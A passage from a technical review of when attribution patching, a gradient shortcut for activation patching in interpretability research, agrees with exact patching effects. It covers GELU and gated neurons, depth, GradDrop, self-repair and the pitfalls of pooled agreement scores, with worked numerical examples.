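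The RelP correction raised the two correlations to 0.992 and 0.956. In GPT-2, it changes the gradient only at normalisation steps and activation functions. A patch to the first MLP layer's output is applied after that layer's activation functions, so the improvement must come from better gradients through later layers. The effect of patching this output is hard to estimate because of how the rest of the model responds to it.

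Whole-layer estimates can also be poor well beyond the first layer. Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 45.6% for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual prompts. Their 980 records match 35 prompts times 28 layers, so the first layer would supply only 35 of them, and removing those would hardly change the median. Some of the remaining layers may have negligible effects, for which a large relative error matters little.

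The task may explain why GPT-2's later MLP layers looked so much better. IOI depends mostly on attention heads that move information between positions. Nanda guessed that attribution patching would work badly when a few MLP layers matter a lot, since their neurons are more likely to be saturated. He thought it might work when many MLP layers contribute, if most neurons aren't saturated and the layers don't build heavily on one another. Factual recall probably relies more on MLP layers than IOI does, so good MLP estimates on IOI are weak evidence that the estimates will be good on other tasks.

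Checking the first MLP layer exactly takes little compute. In the John and Mary prompts, GPT-2 needs five forward passes because the layer's output can differ only at the changed name and the tokens after it. Pythia needs one because the layer's output changes only at the name itself.

### Patching a neuron before or after its activation function

In GPT-2 and Pythia, each neuron computes an input *z* from the residual stream and applies an activation function *f* to get its activation *a* = *f*(*z*). A researcher can replace *z* with its value from the other prompt, *z* + δ, or overwrite *a* with the stored activation from that prompt, *f*(*z* + δ). The exact effect is the same because the rest of the model receives the same activation either way.

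The two estimates are different:

- before the activation function: *f*′(*z*) · δ · ∂*M*/∂*a*
- after the activation function: [*f*(*z* + δ) − *f*(*z*)] · ∂*M*/∂*a*

Both contain the same downstream gradient, ∂*M*/∂*a*. They differ only in whether they use the true change in the neuron's activation or a straight-line prediction of it. For GELU, the activation function in both model families, the prediction can be far off:

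| Neuron's input moves | True change in activation | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | +1.113 | +1.083 |
| From 0 to 1 | +0.841 | +0.500 |
| From 1 to −2 | −0.887 | −3.250 |
| From −2 to 1 | +0.887 | −0.256 |

The last row has the wrong sign. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75. Below that input, its slope is negative, so the gradient predicts that increasing the input will lower the activation, even though a large enough increase switches the neuron on.

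Taking the gradient after the activation function avoids this error for the same reason that Kramár and colleagues' query-key fix works. Both methods compute the first nonlinear step exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. For neurons this needs no extra computation, because the two forward passes already produce both activations.

In Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. The two sets of results contain the same number of records, which suggests they cover the same neurons and prompts, although the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, the gap can come only from the straight-line approximation to GELU.

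The comparison in Pythia-410M is less controlled. The errors were 35.2% and 4.3%, but there were about twice as many records before the activation function as after it, so differences between the neurons in the two sets could explain some of the gap.

Measuring after the activation function also works better than correcting an estimate taken before it. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction reduced the error before the activation function to 15.6% in Pythia-2.8B and 11.7% in Pythia-410M, using about three times the compute. Ordinary attribution patching after the activation function had less than half as much error in both models.

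### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that attribution patching's error comes mainly from the downstream network, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. This must be true for MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors, because they are patched after any activation function in the component. When a neuron is patched before its activation function, both can contribute to the error.

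The evidence for this claim comes from three model families, in which the curvature of the output score, *d*²*M*/*dz*², was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the activation function, *f*″(*z*). The correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates raised the error above 750%.

However, these quantities aren't directly comparable. Differentiating *M* once with respect to *z* gives *f*′(*z*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*. Differentiating again gives

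*d*²*M*/*dz*² = *f*″(*z*) · ∂*M*/∂*a* + *f*′(*z*)² · ∂²*M*/∂*a*².

The part with *f*″(*z*) comes from the neuron's activation function, and the part with ∂²*M*/∂*a*² comes from the downstream network. A correction for the neuron's own curvature should therefore be ½*f*″(*z*) · ∂*M*/∂*a* · δ². Zhang and Wang write it as ½*f*″(*z*)δ², which leaves out ∂*M*/∂*a*, so they add a change in the neuron's activation to an estimate of the change in the output score.

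To see how much the missing factor can matter, suppose the downstream network is linear, with *M* = 0.05*a*, and a patch moves a GELU neuron's input from 0 to 1.

| | Effect on output score | Error relative to exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.042 | none |
| Attribution patching | 0.025 | 41% |
| Adding ½*f*″(*z*)δ² | 0.424 | 908% |
| Adding ½*f*″(*z*) · ∂*M*/∂*a* · δ² | 0.045 | 7% |

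All the curvature here is in the neuron, yet the correction without ∂*M*/∂*a* gives an error above 900%, so an error above 750% is not evidence that the downstream network is responsible. The near-zero correlation is not evidence of this either, because some neurons affect the output score far more than others. This variation in ∂*M*/∂*a* could hide the relationship between *f*″(*z*) and the total curvature even in a model with no downstream curvature.

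The reported 2-to-66-fold gap is also hard to reconcile with the 750% error. If *f*″(*z*) is smaller than the total curvature, a correction based on it should be smaller than the full second-order correction. The full correction typically changes an estimate by a fraction of the exact effect, so a smaller correction shouldn't typically add an error several times the size of that effect. The 750% figure would make more sense if the uncorrected *f*″(*z*) were much too large, as it would be when ∂*M*/∂*a* is well below 1. A few extreme neurons could also have inflated one of the two figures.

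If Zhang and Wang's code includes ∂*M*/∂*a* and only their written formula omits it, this criticism doesn't apply. But their other results would still contradict the claim for these neurons.

The fall from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B is the strongest of these results because the comparison removes only the neuron's own nonlinearity and leaves the downstream network in place. The second-order correction shows a similar pattern. It reduced the error by 56% to 67% before the activation function, where it corrects for curvature from both the neuron and the downstream network, but by only 2% to 7% after the activation function, where it corrects for the downstream network alone. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain to near-linear behaviour after the activation function.

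In the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M, only the final normalisation lies between the neurons and the raw logits, so there is almost no downstream curvature. Yet when the output score was the raw logit, the median error for 128 of these neurons was 33.3%, close to the 35.2% for neurons throughout the model.

Zhang and Wang's theoretical argument suggests that the neuron is the main source of curvature. They reason that most of the path after a neuron is linear. If so, ∂²*M*/∂*a*² is small, and most of the total curvature comes from *f*″(*z*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*.

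The neuron's own activation function is therefore probably the main cause of error for patches made before it. Computing both parts of the formula for the same neurons would test this directly. The ordinary backward pass already computes ∂*M*/∂*a*, and *f*″(*z*) has a simple formula.

### What changes in gated layers

Qwen, Gemma and Llama use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two inputs from the residual stream. The model applies an activation function to the gate input *g* and multiplies the result by the other input, *u*:

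*a* = *f*(*g*) · *u*.

Patching *g* is therefore no longer the same intervention as patching *a*. Suppose *f*(*g*) is 0.5 and *u* is 2 on the prompt being patched, while *f*(*g*) is 1 and *u* is −2 on the other prompt. The neuron's activation is 1 before the patch. Patching *g* alone raises it to 2, because *u* keeps its old value, but patching *a* lowers it to −2. If the downstream network is roughly linear, the exact effects have opposite signs, so comparing the two errors wouldn't isolate the activation function's contribution.

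To make the same comparison as in an ungated layer, a researcher would have to patch *g* and then *f*(*g*) while holding *u* fixed. Patching *u* alone causes no error within the neuron, because *a* changes in proportion to *u*. Patching *a* causes none either, because its stored value already includes the changes in both *g* and *u*.

A patch earlier in the model can change *g* and *u* together. The neuron's own contribution to the curvature along the patch is then

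∂*M*/∂*a* · [*f*″(*g*) · *u* · δ*g*² + 2*f*′(*g*) · δ*g* · δ*u*].

The term containing both δ*g* and δ*u* comes from the multiplication, so it would remain even if *f* were linear. In the example above, the neuron's activation falls by 3 when both inputs change. Adding the two separate effects gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, a third of the true change, even if the estimate uses the true change in *f*(*g*).

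RelP, like GIM, halves the gradient at these multiplications, which corrects the double counting when a patch sets both factors to zero. But in the example above, halving would change the prediction from −1 to −0.5, further from the true value of −3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP gave higher MLP correlations in all three of their gated models, but they didn't test the halving separately from RelP's other changes.

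Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction works similarly well in gated models, but their results for those models cover attention heads and, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whole MLP outputs. They did not measure neurons before and after the activation function in a gated model, so the gap they found in Pythia may be larger or smaller there. Neuron estimates can still be accurate in a gated model. In a separate paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured summed relative errors under 2% for neurons in Gemma-2-9B.

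Gating also doesn't readily explain why attribution patching had higher MLP-output correlations in Gemma2-2B and Qwen2-0.5B than in any GPT-2 or Pythia model. A patch to a layer's output is applied after that layer's own gates, and the gates in later layers add another source of curvature. The correlations may be higher because the first MLP layer matters less on IOI in these two models. Comparing its exact effect with those of the other MLP layers would test this. Gemma 2 uses a shared embedding matrix, as GPT-2 does, so sharing alone doesn't produce a low MLP correlation.

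## Early and late layers

Depth alone is a weak guide to attribution patching's accuracy, partly because the error depends on how strongly later layers respond to a patch as well as on how many there are. A component near the end of a model has few nonlinear layers after it, so its effect should be easier to estimate than that of a component near the start. Measurements on GPT-2's attention heads fit this expectation, but most of the evidence from other models doesn't.

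### What comes after a patch at each depth

The expectation is easiest to see by counting what a patched head output can still affect in GPT-2 Small.

| Patched head output | Later heads | Later MLP layers | Later normalisation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 132 | 12 | 24 |
| Layer 5 | 72 | 7 | 14 |
| Layer 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These counts are upper limits because part of a patch's effect stays in the residual stream and goes straight to the final normalisation, and a later head that is unaffected by the patched information adds no error. The number of normalisation steps seems to matter little for residual-stream patches, since removing all of them from GPT-2 Small did not reduce the average error across layers.

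Zhang and Wang offer only a rough intuition for how depth affects the error. If each later layer's curvature stays at its unpatched value and layers don't interact, the error is a sum of one second-order term per later layer, plus a remainder. The sum therefore has more terms for early components, although terms with opposite signs can cancel. Real layers do interact, and Zhang and Wang cite work in which bounds on curvature grow multiplicatively with depth.

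### The remainder in GPT-2 and Gemma

The best evidence for the expectation comes from Zhang and Wang's estimates of *L*₃ for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts. This constant limits how fast the curvature can change along a patch and therefore bounds the remainder. Its median fell steadily with depth, from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.001–0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in layer 11.

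The true fall may be even steeper. Zhang and Wang's probes can only underestimate *L*₃, and they probably do so most in layer 0, where failures of the resulting bound were concentrated.

The bound on the remainder is *L*₃‖δ‖³/6, so it depends on the length of the displacement as well as on *L*₃. A 650-fold fall in *L*₃ therefore doesn't mean that the error falls 650-fold. If displacements were 8.7 times as long in layer 11 as in layer 0, the bound would be the same in both layers. Zhang and Wang don't report displacement lengths by layer.

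Scale could also explain some of the fall in *L*₃. If the residual stream and the displacement both doubled in length and the model's output stayed the same, *L*₃ would be an eighth as large but the remainder would not change. The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so *L*₃ could fall with depth even if the estimates didn't improve.

Zhang and Wang say the fall also explains why their second-order correction helps early and middle heads most. But *L*₃ bounds the error left after this correction, so a large value in early layers means the correction may leave more error there, not that it removes more.

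Gemma-2-2B doesn't show the same trend. The median *L*₃ stays between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 across all 26 layers, but single heads reach 0.70 in layer 3 and 0.42 in layer 7. Zhang and Wang think Gemma's gated MLP layers and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, spread the nonlinearity more evenly across layers. They didn't test this, and the two models also differ in size, training data and normalisation.

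### Errors in the middle and at the end

On IOI in Pythia-410M, the estimates are least reliable in the middle of the model. Zhang and Wang plotted reliability scores by layer for the quarter of heads with the largest exact effects. The scores, where higher means less reliable, peaked in layers 11 to 15 of 24. Zhang and Wang also report the largest errors in those layers. If the number of later layers were the main cause, the scores would peak in the first layers, which have the most layers after them.

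Zhang and Wang identify these as the layers that contain the model's IOI circuit. The peak plausibly occurs because heads there supply information that determines where later heads attend, so their effects pass through softmaxes that respond strongly to the patch. If so, the peak could move to other layers on a different task.

The exact shape of this profile is uncertain. A reliability score measures only the second-order term, and IOI in Pythia-410M is the task where adding that term made the estimates worse. The remaining higher-order terms must therefore be large for some of the important heads, and the score doesn't show where they are largest.

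Estimates can also be poor in the last layer, because being late in the model only reduces error from nonlinearities further downstream. For neurons patched before their activation function, the median error in Pythia-410M's last MLP layer was about the same as in the whole model, because most of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function. The same should apply to queries and keys, which pass through their own head's softmax at any depth.

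The best-documented failure of attribution patching in early layers is at the first MLP layer. This failure is weak evidence about how accuracy varies with depth, because the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embedding and the layers just after it don't.

### Absolute and relative error can point in opposite directions

Components at different depths can have very different effect sizes. Suppose an early component has an exact effect of 0.02 and an estimated effect of 0.01, and a late one has an exact effect of 1.0 and an estimated effect of 0.9. The late component has ten times the absolute error (0.1 against 0.01) but a fifth of the relative error (10% against 50%).

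For sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, for example, the mean absolute error is 14 times as large in layer 9 as in layer 5. Zhang and Wang attribute this to larger effects in later layers. We can check this explanation using the correlations they report, because for a correlation *r*, the scatter around the best-fitting line is √(1 − *r*²) times the overall spread of the estimates.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
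|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact effects | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Scatter as a share of the spread | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Larger effects therefore seem to explain most of the 14-fold difference, as Zhang and Wang say. But the relative scatter is still about twice as large in layer 9, the opposite of the simple expectation. Both figures are small, and a few features with large effects could dominate them, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

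Comparisons between whole models have the same problem. Zhang and Wang patched attention heads on 49 factual prompts, swapping one entity for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The mean absolute error was 0.0034 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and 0.0027 in Pythia-410M, which has 24. Their second-order correction reduced the error slightly more in Pythia (59% against 54%), which they suggest is because it is deeper. Without the sizes of the exact effects, neither comparison shows which model has the better estimates.

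A useful depth profile would show each layer's summed absolute error divided by its summed absolute exact effects. Zhang and colleagues used this ratio but tested neurons in only three layers per model.

### Two robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* provides a comparison from two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both use a vision-language model to read the camera images and the written instruction, and a separate transformer to generate the robot's movements. The researchers patched only this second transformer, which has 32 layers in GR00T N1.7. They don't state the number for π0.5, but they call the layers after layer 12 its final ones, so it probably has far fewer.

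The study used 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks. The corrupted inputs replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. The output score was the squared error between the model's prediction and the target from the demonstration. The study estimated effects with attribution patching and measured exact effects for a subset of layers.

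The researchers say they patched the residual stream, but they patched immediately after the attention layer's output projection. In most implementations, this would be the attention output before the model adds it to the stream. Attribution patching usually estimates attention outputs well in language models, so the result for π0.5 would be more surprising if they patched the attention output.

The Pearson correlations are 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, and their p-values imply about 98 and 63 data points respectively. If the 63 points are independent, the 95% interval for π0.5 runs from about −0.16 to 0.33, so the true correlation is unlikely to be strong.

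The result for GR00T N1.7 is good evidence that the effects of early layers aren't always hard to estimate. Most of the model's response to the instruction is in layers 0 to 10, and more than 20 layers follow. Large effects strongly influence a Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.946 would be unlikely if the estimates for those early layers were poor.

For π0.5, the researchers give two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In one, the mismatch is worst in early layers, such as 0, 1 and 5, which they explain by the number of nonlinear layers that follow. In the other, the estimates track exact effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimate them in later ones. The second account leaves out reversed directions, which may partly explain the difference. One account may also describe absolute error and the other relative error. The largest effects, and so perhaps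 the largest absolute gaps, are in early layers.

In the most severe errors, the estimates had the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35, at least 38 times larger in magnitude. Three of these layers are early, but layer 14 is near the end.

These errors must come from nonlinearity inside the model or from a numerical or coding problem, because the squared-error score can't explain them. A squared error curves upwards, so if everything between the patch and the prediction were linear, the exact effect could never be lower than the estimate, but here it was much lower. The researchers suggest a threshold or saturation effect. They also ran both models at their default precision, which may mix number formats, and rounding could distort estimates as small as 0.0002.

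A study of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 concludes that attribution patching's reliability depends on the model. The results don't show which difference between the models matters. GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, while π0.5 shares its attention with the vision-language model, but the two also differ in many other ways.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

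Depth also matters because later layers can counteract a component's direct effect. Suppose a head raises the score by 2 through the direct path and, based on the gradient, later layers should lower it by 1.9. The estimated effect is 0.1. If later layers actually lower the score by only 1.5, the exact effect is 0.5, five times the estimate.

The gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 27%. But the indirect effect is three times the size of the total, so the relative error is also three times as large:

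relative error of the total = relative error of the indirect part × |indirect effect| / |total effect|.

With the figures above, this is 27% × 1.5 / 0.5, or 80%.

Cancellation can't happen to a component with nothing nonlinear after it except the final normalisation, because the component has no indirect effect. Components in earlier layers have more indirect paths, so their effects have more chances to cancel. Only components at the final token position affect the prediction directly, but at other positions two indirect paths can still cancel each other.

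### GradDrop

GradDrop is the part of AtP* that deals with cancellation. Kramár and colleagues take one layer at a time, set the gradient through its contribution to the residual stream to zero, and recompute every component's estimate. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its unpatched value. If the layer carried the effect that was cancelling the rest, the estimate rises.

They repeat this for all *L* layers. With *E*ₗ as a component's estimate when layer *l* is blocked,

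GradDrop score = (|*E*₁| + |*E*₂| + … + |*E*ₗ| + … + |*E*_L|) / (*L* − 1).

The divisor is *L* − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. A component that has only a direct effect therefore keeps its original score. Kramár and colleagues average this score over prompt pairs.

In the example above, suppose the model has 12 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect.

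| Blocked layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The component's own layer | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 2.0 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 0.1 |

The sum is 3.0, so the GradDrop score is 3.0 / 11, or 0.27. This is still below the exact effect of 0.5, but closer than the original 0.1.

The improvement depends on the number of layers. In a 36-layer model with the same effects, the score would be only 0.15, because 34 layers would each give 0.1 and one would give 2.0. GradDrop also doesn't correct the gradient's error in estimating the indirect effect, and it loses the effect's sign. It is therefore more useful for ranking components before running activation patching than for estimating the size of their effects.

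GradDrop needs *L* backward passes in addition to ordinary attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to (*L* + 1)/2, since blocking a layer doesn't change the gradients above it. For 36 layers, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes. This is far less compute than patching every component takes, but several times more than the original estimate takes.

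The extra compute is easiest to justify for a single prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompts, so a component that attribution patching misses on one pair often has a larger estimate on another. Averaging over many pairs therefore reduces GradDrop's benefit. They recommend the full AtP* for single pairs and leave GradDrop out for larger sets.

### When later layers compensate for a patch

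A component's indirect effect often opposes its direct effect because later layers partly compensate when it is patched. Researchers call this compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect. The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on how the compensation changes as the activation moves toward its patched value.

Suppose the direct effect is 2 and later layers remove 1.5 of it by the end of the patch, so the exact effect is always 0.5.

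| How later layers respond | Compensation the gradient predicts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the change | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Only after a threshold | 0 | 2.0 |
| Strongly at first, then levelling off | −1.9 | 0.1 |

Attribution patching is accurate when the response is proportional, but both methods then give the component a low score. A response with a threshold produces a false positive, and one that levels off produces the false negative in the earlier example.

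Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that using activation patching as the reference can hide components whose effects later layers compensate for. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, because one of its terms blocks the compensating layer. A GradDrop score can therefore be higher than the exact effect and still be informative about the component, although an evaluation against activation patching would count it as an error.

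*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* suggests that self-repair may be why some of the last layers in both robot-control models have negative estimates, but doesn't test this. Self-repair is a less natural explanation there than in early layers, because few layers remain to compensate.

### Direct contributions are not gradient estimates

Researchers who want only direct effects can compute them for every component without attribution patching, but the results can disagree sharply with activation patching. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports this disagreement in reward models, which are language models that output a single score for the quality of a response. Developers use these scores to train other models.

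The reward is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a fixed vector, plus a constant. Nadaf therefore split the reward into one contribution per attention or MLP layer by taking the dot product of each layer's output with the same fixed vector. He compared these contributions with exact patching effects on about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and −0.027 in ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

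Nadaf calls this a failure of "linear attribution", but the result doesn't test attribution patching, because the contributions involve no gradient. They measure only what a layer adds directly to the reward and omit the effects of its output through later layers. A gradient estimate includes those indirect effects, though it may get their size wrong. The comparison also mixes token positions, since the contributions come from the final token only, while the patches replace a layer's output at every token.

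Depth may explain why the correlation in Skywork is negative. Nadaf added up contributions layer by layer and found that the difference between the two responses reached half its final value only about 90% of the way through the model. Late layers therefore make most of the direct contribution, while patching an early layer can change the output of every layer after it. In ArmoRM, the difference reached half its final value earlier, 64% to 78% of the way through, and the correlation was close to zero. Nadaf instead suggests that redundant pathways compensate for patched components, and both explanations could be true.

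Direct contributions and gradient estimates should agree best near the end of a model, where few indirect paths to the output remain. Running attribution patching on the same response pairs would show how much of the disagreement in earlier layers arises because direct contributions omit those paths.

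## What one pooled score conceals

An agreement score computed over all components at once can be high even if the estimates are useless within every component type. It can also be close to zero when attribution patching is accurate for every component but one. Both are risks because accuracy and typical effect size vary widely between component types, layers and token positions.

### Agreement that comes from differences between groups

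Suppose three attention heads have exact effects of 1, 2 and 3, and attribution patching estimates them as 3, 2 and 1. Three residual-stream positions have exact effects of 11, 12 and 13, with estimates of 13, 12 and 11. The estimates reverse the order within each group, but the Pearson correlation over all six components is 0.95.

| Measure | Heads | Residual-stream positions | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
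| Pearson correlation | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 |
| Spearman rank correlation | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.54 |
| Kendall rank correlation | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Summed relative error | 67% | 11% | 19% |

To compute a Pearson correlation, we first multiply each component's distance from the mean exact effect by its distance from the mean estimate, then add up the products. Here they sum to 146, with 150 coming from the gap between the groups and −4 from the reversed order within them. We then divide by 154, the sum of squared distances in each list, to get a correlation of about 0.95. Replacing every estimate with its group's average would raise the correlation to 0.99, even though the estimates would no longer distinguish between components in the same group.

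Groups with different average effects also occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* groups the estimated effects of edges in the IOI circuit by the role of the head each edge starts from. Edges from name movers, which copy the correct name to the output, mostly have negative estimates because corrupting them lowers the score, while edges from negative name movers mostly have positive estimates. If the exact effects have the same signs, the estimates will correlate with them over all these edges even if the estimates can't distinguish one name-mover edge from another.

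Token positions can cause the same problem. In the John and Mary prompts, nine of the 14 tokens come before the changed name, so both methods give exactly zero there. Suppose the exact effects at the other five positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the estimates are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation over these five is −1, but including the nine zeros raises it to 0.49. Any agreement score should therefore exclude positions that the corruption can't affect.

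### One bad estimate among good ones

Suppose a model has twelve MLP layers. Attribution patching gives zero for the first layer, whose exact effect is 20, and is exactly right for the other eleven, whose effects are 1 through 11. The Pearson correlation between estimated and exact effects is 0.16 over all twelve layers, but 1.00 without the first. Spearman's correlation over all twelve falls only to 0.54, because it compares ranks, and an error of any size can move a layer by at most eleven places.

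The first MLP layer may have lowered the score for GPT-2 Small in this way. Reporting a separate score for each group is more useful than reporting a single, better score that leaves that layer out, which would hide a real failure.

A single component can also make poor estimates look good. If the exact effects are 1, 2, 3 and 11 and the estimates are 3, 2, 1 and 11, the correlation is 0.94, entirely because of the last component.

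The edge study examines three outliers from a task about Python documentation, all edges whose effects attribution patching clearly overestimated. All three start at the model's embeddings. The researchers suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, much as Nanda suspected for the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. They don't report the correlation without the embedding edges, so we can't tell how much these edges lowered it.

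A pooled score can also hide differences between groups of prompts. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, attribution patching's estimates correlated poorly with the exact effects for the robot-control model π0.5, but in early layers they were reasonable for most corruptions. Reversing directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions had a negative exact effect, but attribution patching predicted a positive one, larger than for any other kind of corruption.

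### Different scores for the same heads

On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang report a median head error of 7.4% but a top-5 error of 51.7%. As in Pythia-410M, the two scores describe different heads and use different denominators. The median error appears to be relative to each head's own effect, so an error of 0.001 on an effect of 0.01 counts as 10%. The top-5 error is relative to the range of exact effects, so if that range runs from −0.2 to 1.0, an error of 0.1 counts as 8.3%, whatever the head's own effect.

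Top-5 errors run from 7.4% to 68.7% across Zhang and Wang's fourteen combinations of model and task, but it isn't obvious which of these should count as bad. If the five largest effects were 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the rest were close to zero, estimating zero for every head would give a top-5 error of 35%. That is lower than any of attribution patching's errors on factual prompts (41.6% to 68.7%). The real effects may be distributed differently, so this doesn't show that attribution patching did worse than all-zero estimates would have. Zhang and Wang don't report the score for all-zero estimates, though calculating it would need no further patching. Summed relative error is easier to interpret, because all-zero estimates always score 100%.

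Rank correlation can even reverse a comparison between two settings:

| | Pythia-410M, IOI | Gemma-2-2B, factual |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Top-5 relative error | 22.3% | 51.7% |
| Share of the top 5 heads found | 81.6% | 47.3% |
| Share of the top 10 heads found | 69.8% | 49.3% |

These two Kendall correlations are the lowest and highest that Zhang and Wang report. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.35 means the estimates put about 68% of pairs of heads in the right order, and 0.72 means 86%. The estimates are much better in Gemma by this measure, but they are better in Pythia by every other measure in the table.

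About 90% of the pairs of attention heads in Pythia-410M contain no head from the top 20, so a researcher who wants to know which heads to study should give more weight to the shares of top heads that attribution patching finds.

The order of averaging also matters. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang report a top-10 overlap of 80% in one table and 93.2% in another. The overlap for a single ranking is always a multiple of 10%, so the 93.2% must be an average over several rankings, presumably one per prompt. The 80% appears to come from averaging each head's effects over prompts and then ranking the heads once. The two tables may also use different numbers of prompts.

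In Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, attribution patching looks more accurate when its scores are averaged over prompts before being evaluated. Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute scores and got a perfect 1.00 on NDCG@5, which measures how well a ranking places the most important items in its first five places. Yet in the table above, the estimates found fewer than half of the top five heads. Averaged rankings suit questions about a task as a whole, but they can hide poor estimates on individual prompts.

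### Weak agreement but good circuit recovery

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found that estimates can agree poorly with exact effects and still be useful for finding circuits. Its R² of 0.27 and slope of 0.531 come from edges in a four-layer model with attention but no MLP layers, so MLP activation functions can't explain the disagreement.

The researchers ranked edges by the absolute size of their estimates, then tested whether the ranking separated the edges of known circuits from the rest. Earlier researchers had found these circuits largely by hand. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it.

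One comparison tested attribution patching against ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a search that uses activation patching to decide which edges to remove. Attribution patching had the largest area under the curve on two of three tasks. ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its output score.

The area under the curve depends only on how edges in the circuit rank against edges outside it. It doesn't change if every estimate is off by the same factor, or if edges swap places within either group. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in Zhang and Wang's version of the graph, and attribution patching can score well by giving most of the irrelevant ones small estimates.

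ACDC also removes edges as it goes, so whether it keeps an edge can depend on which ones it has already removed, not just on the edge's exact effect. Ranking all edges by their exact effects would test the approximation better, but the researchers did this only for the Python task because it took too much compute in GPT-2 Small. The study is therefore good evidence that gradient estimates can compete with one particular exact search, but not that they are better than exact effects.

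Exact measurements still helped on the Python task, where using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest did better than attribution patching alone. The researchers also acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so an edge counted as a false positive may belong in the circuit.

### Agreement does not establish that a circuit works

Researchers usually also want a circuit to be faithful, meaning that the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Faithfulness is separate from whether each estimate matches its exact effect, because a faithfulness test corrupts many components together, while activation patching changes one at a time.

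*Have Faith in Faithfulness* shows that overlap with a known circuit can be misleading. The smallest circuit built from gradient estimates that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

They also found a case where overlap with an activation-patching circuit was misleading. On subject–verb agreement, they compared circuits of about 250 edges built with attribution patching and with gradients averaged over the path between the two prompts. The attribution-patching circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the averaged-gradient circuit did, but it performed much worse than either of them. The researchers think it was missing a crucial edge from the model's input to the first MLP layer. An overlap score weights every edge equally, even though a circuit without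 that edge may not work at all.

Perfect agreement doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit either. If either of two heads can supply the correct answer on its own, the exact effect of corrupting just one is zero. Estimates of zero would then be accurate, but a circuit that leaves out both heads will fail. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* makes the related criticism that edge attribution patching scores each edge without considering whether other edges are present.

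Exact single-head patching also misses known parts of the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three main name-mover heads when they swapped a name and measured the logit difference. Attribution patching estimates that matched these effects perfectly would also miss the other two.

More accurate estimates often lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang applied a multi-step version of their second-order correction to edges and tested the resulting circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In five of six settings, these circuits scored better than those from attribution patching or path-averaged gradients on both of the benchmark's measures.

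The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where path-averaged gradients scored 3.29 and the correction scored 2.15 on the measure of preserved performance (higher is better). The path-averaged method moves all components towards their corrupted values together, so its scores include interactions that single-edge effects omit. But plain attribution patching did best in that setting on the benchmark's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour. Even two tests of the same circuits can disagree, so a study should report faithfulness separately from agreement.

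### A stratified report

Reporting agreement separately for each stratum, a group of similar components, avoids most of the pooling problems. The procedure could run as follows.

1. Fix the prompt pairs, the output score, the direction of patching and the run that supplies the gradient. Agreement under one set-up may not carry over to another.
2. Divide the components by type, by the point where the patch is made, and by depth. Neurons before and after the activation function belong in separate strata, as do queries, keys and head outputs. The first layer should have its own strata because its MLP is a known failure.
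3. In each stratum, sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates and split the list into equal groups. Draw the same number at random from every group, including the one with the smallest estimates.
4. Run activation patching on the sampled components for every prompt pair.
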